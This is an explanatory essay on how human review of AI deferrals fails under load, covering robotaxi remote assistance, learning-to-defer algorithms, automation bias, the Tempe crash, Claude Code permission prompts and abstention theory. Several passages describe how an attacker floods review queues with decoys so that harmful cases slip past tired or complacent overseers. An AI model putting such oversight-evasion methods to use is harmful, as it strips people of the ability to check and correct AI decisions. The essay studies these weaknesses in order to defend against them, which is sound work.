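The blackout doesn't show how easily an attacker could cause a backlog of requests. Cutting power to a third of a city is much harder than putting two boxes beside a lane, but the boxes would stop only the cars that came past. The blackout also doesn't show how many requests it takes to overload the agents, because Waymo has not published the number of requests or how long each one took.

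### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any given time as of 17 February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 cars. The agents answer requests with advice, which the car can reject. They do not watch the cars continuously.

This may be enough on a normal day. If each request takes one minute, 70 agents can handle 4,200 requests an hour, so each car in the fleet could ask for help 1.4 times an hour. But in a blackout, a car could reach a dark traffic signal every few minutes.

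Even so, the published figures don't fully explain the backlog. Suppose the cars had asked about all 7,000 signals, with the requests spread evenly over six hours. Seventy agents could have kept up if each request took less than about 3.6 minutes and no other cars needed help. The requests may have come much closer together or taken longer, or fewer agents may have been available in December.

Smith suggests another possible cause, based on what he has seen in the industry. If a company sorts and assigns requests badly, delays can compound beyond what a shortage of agents alone would cause. Pictures from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. An agent who answers requests in the order they arrive might spend time on a car that cannot move until the one in front of it does.

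Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles, called Waymo's problems during the blackout an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent fault in the cars' software, Fortune reported. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having problems, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake with thousands of robotaxis on the road. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require companies to keep backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

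Waymo has since added an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and it can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. These changes should help in the next power cut, but an attacker could look for another way to trigger requests. More agents would help whatever the cause. A Waymo manager told the hearing that the company can add agents as demand rises, but its representatives gave no figures for extra staff, KQED reported.

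Cars got stuck again on 4 July 2026, when heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo vehicles in San Francisco's Presidio. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Better handling of dark traffic lights would have done little to help, because the cause was heavy traffic.

California's new rules will produce more information about such events. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists immobilised vehicles among the data companies must report. When local officials close an area during an emergency, companies must also direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. But a car waiting for an available agent, or stuck behind another robotaxi, may be unable to comply. San Francisco has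 asked for further measures, including emergency plans that scale with fleet size and joint exercises to test them.

Outsiders still cannot calculate the utilisation of these remote centres. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, covers the answers of seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox. All seven refused to disclose how often their agents help the cars. Waymo's number of agents is public, but calculating utilisation also requires the number of requests.

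The Markey report focuses more on network delays, which average between 100 and 300 milliseconds one way depending on the company. Those delays matter if they leave an agent with an outdated picture of the road, but a car in a long queue may wait thousands of times longer. Several companies have designed their cars to reach a minimal risk condition, typically at the roadside, if the cars cannot communicate with an agent in time. That is a sensible second fallback if the car can get to the roadside without help.

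The report also found no federal standards for remote assistance. Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate and is working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. More agents would not be enough if they gave poor advice. One Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information.

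### Algorithms that account for the queue

Early research on deferral typically assigned a fixed penalty to each deferred case and assumed that the human answered at once. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) argues that the real penalty is delay, which depends on how busy the reviewers already are. Several algorithms now account for this delay when choosing which cases to defer.

One approach is to limit how many cases each person reviews. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) divides cases into batches, such as a day's work, and sets each person's limit for each batch. It notes that balancing work over a month is different from balancing it every day.

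An attacker can exploit the same difference within a day. The five reviewers in the earlier example can clear 1,200 cases in eight hours, and honest inputs produce 800. If an attacker adds 400 more in the first hour, the daily total exactly meets the quota. But 350 cases are waiting at the end of that hour, a delay of 2.3 hours, and the team needs the rest of the day to catch up.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, let the decision to defer depend on the queue itself. They study social media, where the imbalance is extreme: in 2023, Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. Their algorithm sorts posts into types by features that the software can see. For each new post, it does the following:

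1. It keeps or removes the post, whichever is expected to do less harm for posts of that type.
2. It estimates how much harm a human review would prevent over the post's lifetime.
3. It sends the post for review if that benefit, multiplied by a fixed weight, exceeds the number of posts of the same type already waiting.

Reviewers then work on the type with the most posts waiting, adjusted for how long each type takes to review.

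Suppose half of type A posts do one unit of harm a day and the other half do one unit of good. Whether the software keeps or removes them all, it loses an average of 0.5 units per post each day, or 5 over a ten-day lifetime. Suppose also that 95% of type B posts are harmful, so the software removes them all and loses an average of 0.5 units per post over ten days. With a weight of 4, the algorithm sends type A posts for review while fewer than 20 are waiting, and type B posts while fewer than two are.

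Lykouris and Weng compare the result with an idealised plan with the same posts and reviewers. The average extra loss grows with the square root of the longest lifetime of a post, but it could grow in proportion to that lifetime if the platform relied only on software or sent everything to humans. For a lifetime of 10,000 time steps, these rates give roughly 100 and 10,000, ignoring constants and the number of types.

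The algorithm's assumptions about how many posts arrive hold up well against an attacker, because it allows arrival rates and the number of reviewers to change at any time and needs no forecast of either. During a flood, it stops adding posts to a type's queue once that queue reaches its limit, so the backlog stays bounded.

Their assumption about what the posts contain is much easier to break. It requires the harm of each post to be an independent draw from a distribution that stays fixed for its type. An attacker could send harmless posts that look like type A. Reviewing them prevents no harm, but the algorithm still assigns each review a value of 5 units. If the attacker keeps 20 type A posts waiting, reviewers who take equally long over both types will never get to type B, whose queue stops growing at two.

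Lykouris and Weng also have a version that learns how harmful each type is from the reviewers' decisions. It reserves a place in the queue for posts whose labels would improve later decisions, because the software learns nothing from posts that nobody reviews. But learning could make the attack worse. If nine in ten type A posts are now harmless fakes, only 5% of the type is harmful. A system that learned this would keep all type A posts online and cut the limit on that queue from 20 to two. Half of the honest users' type A posts are harmful, and most of those would then stay up.

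Comparing an algorithm with an idealised plan understates this damage, because the plan is also measured under the flood. An algorithm can come close to the best possible use of its reviewers even when they spend most of their time on an attacker's posts.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model backed by experts with limited time. For each question, the system uses the model's confidence to decide whether to give the model's answer or defer to an expert. It doesn't know at first how reliable each confidence level is, and it learns this only from deferred questions, after they have been through the queue. The total extra loss over T questions grows like log T if the model's accuracy at every confidence level is clearly above or clearly below the point where deferral is worthwhile, and like √T in the worst case.

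If a system learns which confidence levels need no expert review, an attacker could exploit it by finding questions that the model gets wrong with high confidence. Once the system accepts answers at that confidence level, it stops sending those questions to experts, so nobody labels the mistakes. Submitting many low-confidence questions would also delay the labels that the system does receive.

### Deciding which cases no one reviews

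Admission control limits how many cases join the queue, and triage decides which ones go first. Both are reasonable responses to overload, but when more cases arrive than people can review, some will still get no review.

A limit on reviewers' working hours does not by itself determine which cases they review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proves that if excess work waits in a backlog, reviewers never exceed a set amount of review time in any period, whatever cases arrive. This protects the quality of their work. But if cases keep arriving faster than reviewers clear them, the backlog and the delay grow without limit.

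Turning cases away can be much better than accepting them all. Suppose a review is useless after an hour's wait. In the example with 200 cases an hour and a capacity of 150, the wait reaches one hour after three hours of operation. The five reviewers keep working at full speed, but they decide every case that arrives after that point too late. If the operator had turned away 50 cases an hour from the start, the reviewers could have decided the other 150 in time.

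The attacker's gain depends on which 50 cases the operator turns away each hour. If the operator can recognise the injected cases, all the honest ones get a review. If it chooses at random, about 25 honest cases an hour miss out, or 200 over eight hours. If it puts urgent-looking cases first and the attacker makes all 100 injected cases look urgent, only 50 honest cases get a review each hour. Over eight hours, 400 honest cases then miss out, twice as many as with random selection.

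An attacker may also want a case to go unreviewed. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team that checks the output of an AI system and finds that congestion makes reviewers more selective about what they check, because every minute spent on one output delays the rest of the queue. An attacker could flood the team with harmless cases and then send a harmful one that would normally have been checked.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* describes a system that automatically raises its permitted error rate when reviewers are busy, until abstentions fit the available capacity. Under attack, this turns some abstentions into errors, as the hard cap on abstention does. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens by default to a case no one reviews. A platform can hold back an unreviewed photo with little harm, but a robotaxi without an answer may be stopped in a junction.

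Robotaxi operators can also limit the number of cars on the road, which is why Koopman wanted an earlier suspension. Suspending rides prevents new requests but does not answer those already waiting. In San Francisco, incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service.

Waymo told the hearing that it had created a triage-type system for prioritising problems but declined to say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. Such a system would need information about which stopped car is blocking an ambulance, and the car itself may not be able to detect this. The city's dispatchers had that information on 20 December, but they were on hold.

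## When the human reviewer stops checking carefully

A reviewer who gets to a case in time can still decide it wrongly. For a system that defers every input it rejects,

total error = machine error + rejection rate × reviewer error.

Machine error is the share of all inputs that the system answers wrongly. Reviewer error is the share of deferred cases that people decide wrongly. The figures in this table are illustrative:

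| Situation | Machine error | Inputs rejected | Reviewer error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1% | 2% | 5% | 1.1% |
| Attack, reviewers as careful as before | 1% | 42% | 5% | 3.1% |
| Attack, reviewers less careful | 1% | 42% | 20% | 9.4% |

The machine's proved error rate stays at 1%, while total error rises more than eightfold. The extra volume alone adds 2 percentage points, and the reviewer's less careful checking adds the other 6.3.

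Some of these errors may harm no one. If the attacker sends 40 of every 42 rejected inputs, reviewers' mistakes on honest cases rise only from 0.1% to 0.4% of all inputs. The other mistakes are on the attacker's own inputs, where approving a harmful photo does damage but removing a blank one does not.

A reviewer's error rate changes with the workload, the share of cases that are truly bad, and what the system shows the reviewer, so an operator can't treat it as a fixed number.

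### Trusting a system that is usually right

People check an automated system less as they come to rely on it. This is called automation complacency. Automation bias is the related tendency to follow a system's output and discount evidence against it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), the classic review of both, found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. According to the summary of these findings in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), complacency affects experts as well as novices, and training and instruction do little to remove it.

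The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers. The AI was fictitious, and a real product that was wrong 30% of the time might soon lose its users' trust, so the size of the effect may not carry over to hospitals.

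Training reviewers in the weaknesses of AI does not seem to be enough to keep them checking carefully. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions for half of the doctors. About 70% of the doctors consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician. Those given flawed suggestions scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after adjustment. Since only half of their suggestions contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably nearer 28 points.

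Other studies found much smaller effects. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials and West Point cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real medical consultations, found no sign that doctors simply adopted the AI's text, though it didn't test how they would respond to planted errors. By contrast, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave ran three experiments with more than 1,300 people (Wharton Executive Education, 2026), and found much higher reliance on the AI. Participants accepted its wrong answers about 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*.

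Averages hide much of this variation. A meta-analysis cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that wrong advice from clinical software made a wrong judgment 26% more likely, but it drew on few studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of automation bias depends on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. An operator therefore has to measure its own reviewers' error rate instead of taking one from the literature.

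### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

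- 5.6 seconds before impact, the system detected the woman. It kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly.
- 3.9 seconds before impact, the car came out of a curve. An attentive driver could have seen her from there.
- 1.2 seconds before impact, the system determined that a collision was imminent. Its design then suppressed braking for one second, in case the alarm was false and to let the operator take control.
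- About 1 second before impact, the operator looked up at the road. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The one-second pause was in effect a deferral, because the system relied on a person to act. That person had far less time than the drivers in the handover studies needed.

The operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, enough to prevent the crash. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

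Streaming television at the wheel is misconduct whatever the machine does, but the company had made it easier and more dangerous. About five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Supervisors rarely looked at recordings from the cameras facing the operators. The company also kept the manufacturer's emergency braking off while the self-driving system was active, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements.

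When Uber resumed testing, it put a second operator back in each car, left Volvo's automatic braking on and installed a camera system that alerts an operator who looks away for several seconds. These changes address the problem better than warning operators to pay attention, because they don't depend on one person staying alert.

The operator had driven the route in autonomous mode 73 times, and Uber's test cars had covered it about 50,000 times. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing a system's failures when they are rare. Lowering a system's error rate can therefore make people worse at catching the errors that remain. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that overseers lose the skills they need to step in, because the automation does the work that would keep them in practice.

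### What the system tells the reviewer

Unlike the car in Tempe, a selective classifier can alert a person when its confidence is low. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested how to word this alert. Their system sorted photos from automatic cameras in the Serengeti by whether they contained animals, and deferred those with middling scores to a person.

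The researchers recruited 198 people online and gave each of them 80 deferred photos, 20 with each of four messages. They chose the photos so that the system's prediction was right for exactly half.

| What the person saw with the photo | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| The system's prediction | about 56% |
| No message | 58.4% |
| The prediction, and that the system had deferred | about 59% |
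| Only that the system had deferred | 61.9% |

Showing the prediction did more harm than good. When it was wrong, people who saw only the prediction did 8.7 points worse than people who saw no message, and when it was right, they did only 5.1 points better. According to Bondi and colleagues, the gain was smaller because people already tended to agree with the system on the photos it got right. People also followed the prediction more when they were unsure of their own answer.

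Telling people about the deferral helped, perhaps because they expected a difficult photo and concentrated harder. The study didn't test whether the benefit lasts when the message accompanies thousands of photos, as it would during a forced-abstention attack.

Showing the system's confidence alongside its prediction may not solve the problem either. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tried this in a simulated ship-navigation task and found no benefit, although explaining beforehand which information the aid used did help. It might be safer to record the reviewer's own answer before revealing the prediction.

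An operator who puts average human accuracy into the total-error formula will badly underestimate reviewer error, because the photos that confuse the system also tend to confuse people. Individual volunteers had labeled 96.1% of ordinary Serengeti photos correctly, but participants in the experiment got only about 60% of the deferred photos right. The comparison is not exact, because the participants had little training and the sample contained more of the system's mistakes than a normal queue would.

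At the system's planned deferral rate of 1%, a reviewer error rate of 38% adds only about 0.4 percentage points to total error. If an attacker raised deferrals to 42% with equally difficult photos, the same error rate would add 16 points. An attacker may also try to sway reviewers through the content of the cases they see.

### When bad cases become rare

A reviewer can pass a bad case (a miss) or flag a good one (a false alarm). The balance between these mistakes depends on how common bad cases are. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

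*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, which is how well people can tell targets from other things. But it greatly raised the criterion, which is how much evidence people want before they report a target. This held for both novices and professionals.

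When reviewers change their criterion, they make fewer mistakes of one kind and more of the other. Suppose that people who miss 7% of targets also raise false alarms on 7% of the other images. If their misses rise to 30% and their sensitivity stays the same, their false alarms fall to about 0.8%. Because almost all images are harmless, this change is sensible if all mistakes are equally serious, but not if a miss means an undetected tumour or an engine failure.

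Inattention may also play a part. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, shorter shifts might help more than instructions to flag more cases.

Reviewers miss a larger share of bad cases when those cases are rare. An attacker can exploit this low-prevalence effect by adding harmless decoys to the queue. Suppose a queue holds 200 cases, of which 100 are bad. At Wolfe's rates, reviewers miss seven of the bad cases. If an attacker adds 9,800 decoys, bad cases make up only 1% of the queue, and reviewers miss 30 of them, even if they have time to look at every case.

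An operator who tracked only overall accuracy would not notice this problem, because accuracy improves. Misses fall from 3.5% of reviewed cases before the flood to 0.3% afterwards, because the total now includes thousands of decoys that reviewers correctly pass. To catch the problem, the operator has to measure the miss rate on bad cases separately, or weight each kind of mistake by the harm it does.

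A flood of harmful inputs also raises the load, but it makes bad cases more common. Reviewers should then become more suspicious, so they miss a smaller share of bad cases but wrongly flag a larger share of honest users' cases. This is partly an extrapolation, because researchers have mostly compared rare targets with targets that appear half the time, and have seldom tested more frequent ones. A large enough flood could also tire reviewers so much that they miss more, despite their suspicion.

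Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in studies that told people after every trial whether they had been right. Many real reviewers rarely find out, so laboratory figures may overstate the effect in practice. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite when targets are rare and start to count borderline cases as bad. A flood of decoys might then cause false alarms instead of misses. The meta-analysis also found signs that small studies with large effects were more likely to be published, which is another reason to treat the exact figures with caution.

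The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes Wolfe's group made to the task, including having two people search together. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and it also increased false alarms. An operator could do something similar by planting known bad cases in the queue. Planted cases use up review time, but they let the operator measure the miss rate directly, which is impossible with the real cases alone.

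### Approving the fiftieth request

Alert fatigue is the decline in a person's attention as they handle more alerts, most of which turn out not to matter. A flood of decoys worsens it by adding alerts, and also worsens the low-prevalence effect by reducing the share of alerts that are bad.

Some of the best recent figures come from AI agents that ask permission before they act. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user to approve each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Earlier that year, Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quoted the company's figure as 93%. Most commands are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users have stopped checking.

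In a more informative, controlled experiment, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a programming task and replace one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users, but the decline within sessions is what we would expect from alert fatigue.

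In the same experiment, an automated check called auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%, and allowed 116. The testers refused only six of those 116, so adding human review of the allowed commands would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it used these results to justify making the check the default, but the gap is too large for that interest to explain.

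In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Repeated blocks therefore shift the decision to human review, which performed much worse in the experiment, and by then the user has a reason to be impatient.

Users approve plans less readily than permission requests, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Plans come up less often, and the user has a stake in what they contain. People may therefore give better answers when they are asked fewer, more meaningful questions, although plans and permission requests also differ in how often a refusal is justified. This also favours deferring related cases to a reviewer as one question, if the operator can identify them.

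### Where deferral improves decisions

Deferral can work very well when nobody is attacking. In the Serengeti project, a 1% deferral rate would reduce the photos people had to check each month from 109,000 to about 1,000, and the work from 302 hours to about three. The researchers expected people and the system together to be more accurate than either alone.

Medical imaging offers stronger evidence. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that learns from past cases when to accept an AI's reading and when to defer to a clinician. On mammograms from a UK screening programme, it reduced false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers than the usual two readers, and it cut clinicians' workload by 66%. But the comparison used clinicians' past decisions, so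 the results depend on clinicians deciding the same way when they know the AI has deferred. Bondi and colleagues had shown that knowing this can change people's decisions.

In MASAI, a Swedish trial of radiologists at work, an AI system scored the mammograms of about half of the 105,934 women, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported that 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women were detected in this group, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. Radiologists did 44% less reading, and the false alarm rate was almost the same. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the AI changed how much human attention each case received but never replaced it.

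These successes had several conditions in common. The images came from ordinary patients, and nobody had chosen them to confuse the system. The reviewers were specialists who read such images regularly. Using data that resembled the cases in use, the designers could set in advance what share of cases would need more attention, and the staff could handle that many. Clinicians and the AI also tended to make different mistakes, so each could correct some of the other's.

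Forced abstention undermines most of these conditions. The attacker chooses which cases go to human reviewers and how many, and may choose cases that are hard for people as well. So a hospital that has measured good joint accuracy for its model and reviewers on ordinary patients doesn't know how accurate they would be under attack.

Even without an attacker, humans and AI working together are often less accurate than hoped. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, reported by Medical Economics, found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

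Human workload also depends on how well a system chooses which cases to defer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two AI agents whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. An operator who compared only their accuracy would miss this difference of about a third in human workload.

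### What the EU AI Act asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
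- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much, which the article calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

For most systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, now in force, has postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties start in August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

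Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, but awareness of the bias is a weak remedy. The doctors in Pakistan had taken a course on evaluating AI output, and flawed suggestions still misled them. The requirement for two people to confirm a result separately is more promising, provided that the second person doesn't see the first one's answer. Article 14 doesn't limit how many cases one person may review or require overseers to catch a minimum share of planted errors. A provider could supply a stop button, clear instructions and a warning about automation bias, and an overseer with many requests to review might still approve some without reading them.

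## Charging a fixed price for each abstention

Under the PQ guarantee, an abstention on an attacker's input costs nothing, even if it ends with a tired overseer approving a request unread. The simplest correction is to set a price. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and an abstention cost α. A system's loss on a batch is then

loss = share of wrong answers + α × share of abstentions.

If rejected cases go to reviewers who get 5% of them wrong, α is at least 0.05, and counting the reviewers' time and the delay raises it further.

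### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the best policy under such a price. Suppose the best available answer to an input has a probability r of being wrong:

expected cost of answering = r × 1 + (1 − r) × 0 = r

expected cost of abstaining = α

The system should therefore abstain exactly when r is greater than α. If α is 0.1, a system that gives a scan a 93% chance of being normal should answer "normal", and one that gives it an 85% chance should abstain. On a yes-or-no question, the more likely answer is wrong at most half the time, so the system should never abstain when α is above 1/2.

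Operators often limit the abstention rate instead of setting a price. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans. The system has a 1% chance of error on 800 of them, a 12% chance on 150 and a 40% chance on 50. With the price α at 0.2, Chow's rule abstains on the 50 riskiest scans. A 5% cap on abstentions leads to the same choice, and so does any α between 0.12 and 0.40. If the hospital raises the cap to 10%, the system should also abstain on 50 of the 150 scans with a 12% chance of error, picked at random because they are equally risky.

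In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved that this holds generally. Setting a price, capping abstentions and capping the error rate among answered inputs all lead to a threshold on the chance of error, with a random choice between answering and abstaining for inputs exactly at the threshold. In *Learning to Abstain from Binary Prediction*, Balsubramani (2016) found a matching result for worst-case errors: the price that corresponds to a cap equals the number of errors one more abstention would prevent. In the hospital, going from 50 abstentions to 100 prevents six errors, or 0.12 for each extra abstention.

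A fixed price, unlike a cap, lets the abstention rate rise under attack, so a given price matches a given cap for only one mix of inputs. Suppose an attacker adds 1,000 scans, each with a 40% chance of error. With α still at 0.2, the system rejects 1,050 of the 2,000 scans and makes about 26 errors. Under the 5% cap, it can reject only 100, so it answers 950 of the scans it would have rejected at the fixed price and makes about 380 more errors.

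Chow's rule also requires the value of r. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) separates two reasons to abstain. In ambiguity rejection, similar inputs have different labels, and the training data can show how often each label occurs. In novelty rejection, there was little or no training data near the input, so any estimate of r is a guess. Attackers can deliberately choose inputs unlike the training data, and a neural network may still answer them confidently.

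### Choosing abstentions for the worst case

Kalai and Kanade replace the unknown chance of error with the worst case that the training data permits. Their method, min-max abstention, works on a whole batch of unlabeled test inputs:

1. Train a classifier h that gets every training label right.
2. Consider every rule in the class that also gets every training label right. One of them is the correct rule.
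3. For any proposed set of abstentions, work out the loss on the test batch if each of these rules in turn were correct, and note the largest.
4. Choose the abstentions that make this largest loss as small as possible.

In the earlier laboratory example, every training measurement was a failure, so the reagent's working range, if it has one, lies in a single gap between measurements. The classifier h answers "no" everywhere. Suppose 100 test temperatures fall into 50 gaps, two in each. Whichever gap holds the working range, h makes at most two errors, a loss of 0.02. With α at 0.1, abstaining on all 100 temperatures would give a loss of 0.10, so the method answers on all of them.

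Suppose an attacker moves 40 of the temperatures into one empty gap and leaves the other 60 in pairs. Answering them all could produce 40 errors, a loss of 0.40. The method abstains on 38 of the 40, which adds 0.038 to the loss. h can still make at most two errors wherever the working range lies, so the largest possible loss is 0.058. Answering the remaining two doesn't raise that maximum, because h could already make two errors on a pair and the range can't be in two gaps at once.

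### Why the method needs no knowledge of P or Q

The learner has everything the four steps use: the training data, the class of rules, h, α and the actual test inputs. It doesn't need to know the distributions P and Q or the attacker's plan.

The proof compares the method with a learner that knows which inputs the attacker altered and abstains on exactly those. That set of abstentions is one of the options the method considers, so the largest possible loss of the set it chooses is no higher than that set's. The actual loss can't exceed this largest possible loss, because the correct rule is among those the method considered.

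The last step is to bound the loss of the learner with inside information. Its loss is α for each altered input, plus any errors on honest inputs, which can occur only on the few where h and the correct rule disagree. Both rules fit all the training data, so if they disagree on k honest inputs, all k must have landed in the test batch. The two sets are random draws of equal size from the same distribution, so the probability of this is at most 1 in 2ᵏ. A class of VC dimension d can label 2n inputs in at most about (2n)ᵈ ways, so the chance that some pair of rules in the class disagrees in this way is still tiny once k is a few hundred.

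With probability at least 1 − δ, the following bound then holds for every batch the attacker could produce:

loss ≤ α × share of altered inputs + (2d lg 2n + lg 1/δ)/n,

where lg is the logarithm to base 2. When the test inputs are random draws from Q, the corresponding bound is

expected loss ≤ α × total variation distance between P and Q + 2d lg(3n)/n.

The second bound limits only the average loss, because the number of unfamiliar inputs in a random batch varies. Kalai and Kanade give an example in which the loss exceeds the first term by at least α/√n with a fixed positive probability, whatever the learner does. With 100,000 inputs and α at 0.1, α/√n is only about 0.0003. The attack bound avoids this problem because it uses the actual number of inputs the attacker altered.

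An ordinary learning program can find the worst rule in step 3 without checking every rule one at a time, which would be infeasible. The method gives the program many copies of the training data, plus the test inputs with h's answers reversed. The program returns a rule that fits the training data and contradicts h as often as possible on the inputs that h would answer. A standard optimisation routine then adjusts the abstentions and repeats the search. This takes a reasonable number of steps if the learning program always finds the best-fitting rule, but finding that rule is computationally hard for many simple classes. Kalai and Kanade give a fully efficient method for linear regression, where the answers are numbers and the loss is the squared error.

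### What an attack now costs

Suppose again that d is 10, n is 100,000, δ is 0.01 and the attacker alters 40% of the batch. The second term of the attack bound is about 0.0036, so the loss is at most

0.1 × 0.4 + 0.0036 ≈ 0.044 if α is 0.1, and

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.0036 ≈ 0.204 if α is 0.5.

| Share of the batch altered | Largest loss, α = 0.01 | Largest loss, α = 0.1 | Largest loss, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
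| 0% | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 10% | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.054 |
| 40% | 0.008 | 0.044 | 0.204 |
| 100% | 0.014 | 0.104 | 0.504 |

The guarantee now includes the attacker's damage, which is small only if α, the loss charged for each abstention, is small. A classifier that always answered could get all 40,000 altered inputs wrong, a loss of 0.40. Abstention removes about nine-tenths of that loss when α is 0.1 and half when α is 0.5. On yes-or-no questions, a system could also halve the loss by tossing a coin for each altered input, if it knew which inputs were altered.

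A low price, α, makes the loss look small but weakens the limit on abstentions. Without any attack, when all the users are honest, the loss is at most 0.0036. The system can therefore reject at most 3.6% of the batch if α is 0.1, but it could reject 36% if α is 0.01.

The attack bound also doesn't separate honest inputs from altered ones. With 40% altered and α at 0.1, a system could answer every altered input correctly, reject 43,000 of the 60,000 honest inputs, and still meet the bound. The PQ guarantee rules this out, because it allows at most about 5,940 false rejections on the same data. Nothing suggests that min-max abstention would do this, but an operator who needs proof that honest users will get answers can't get it from this bound.

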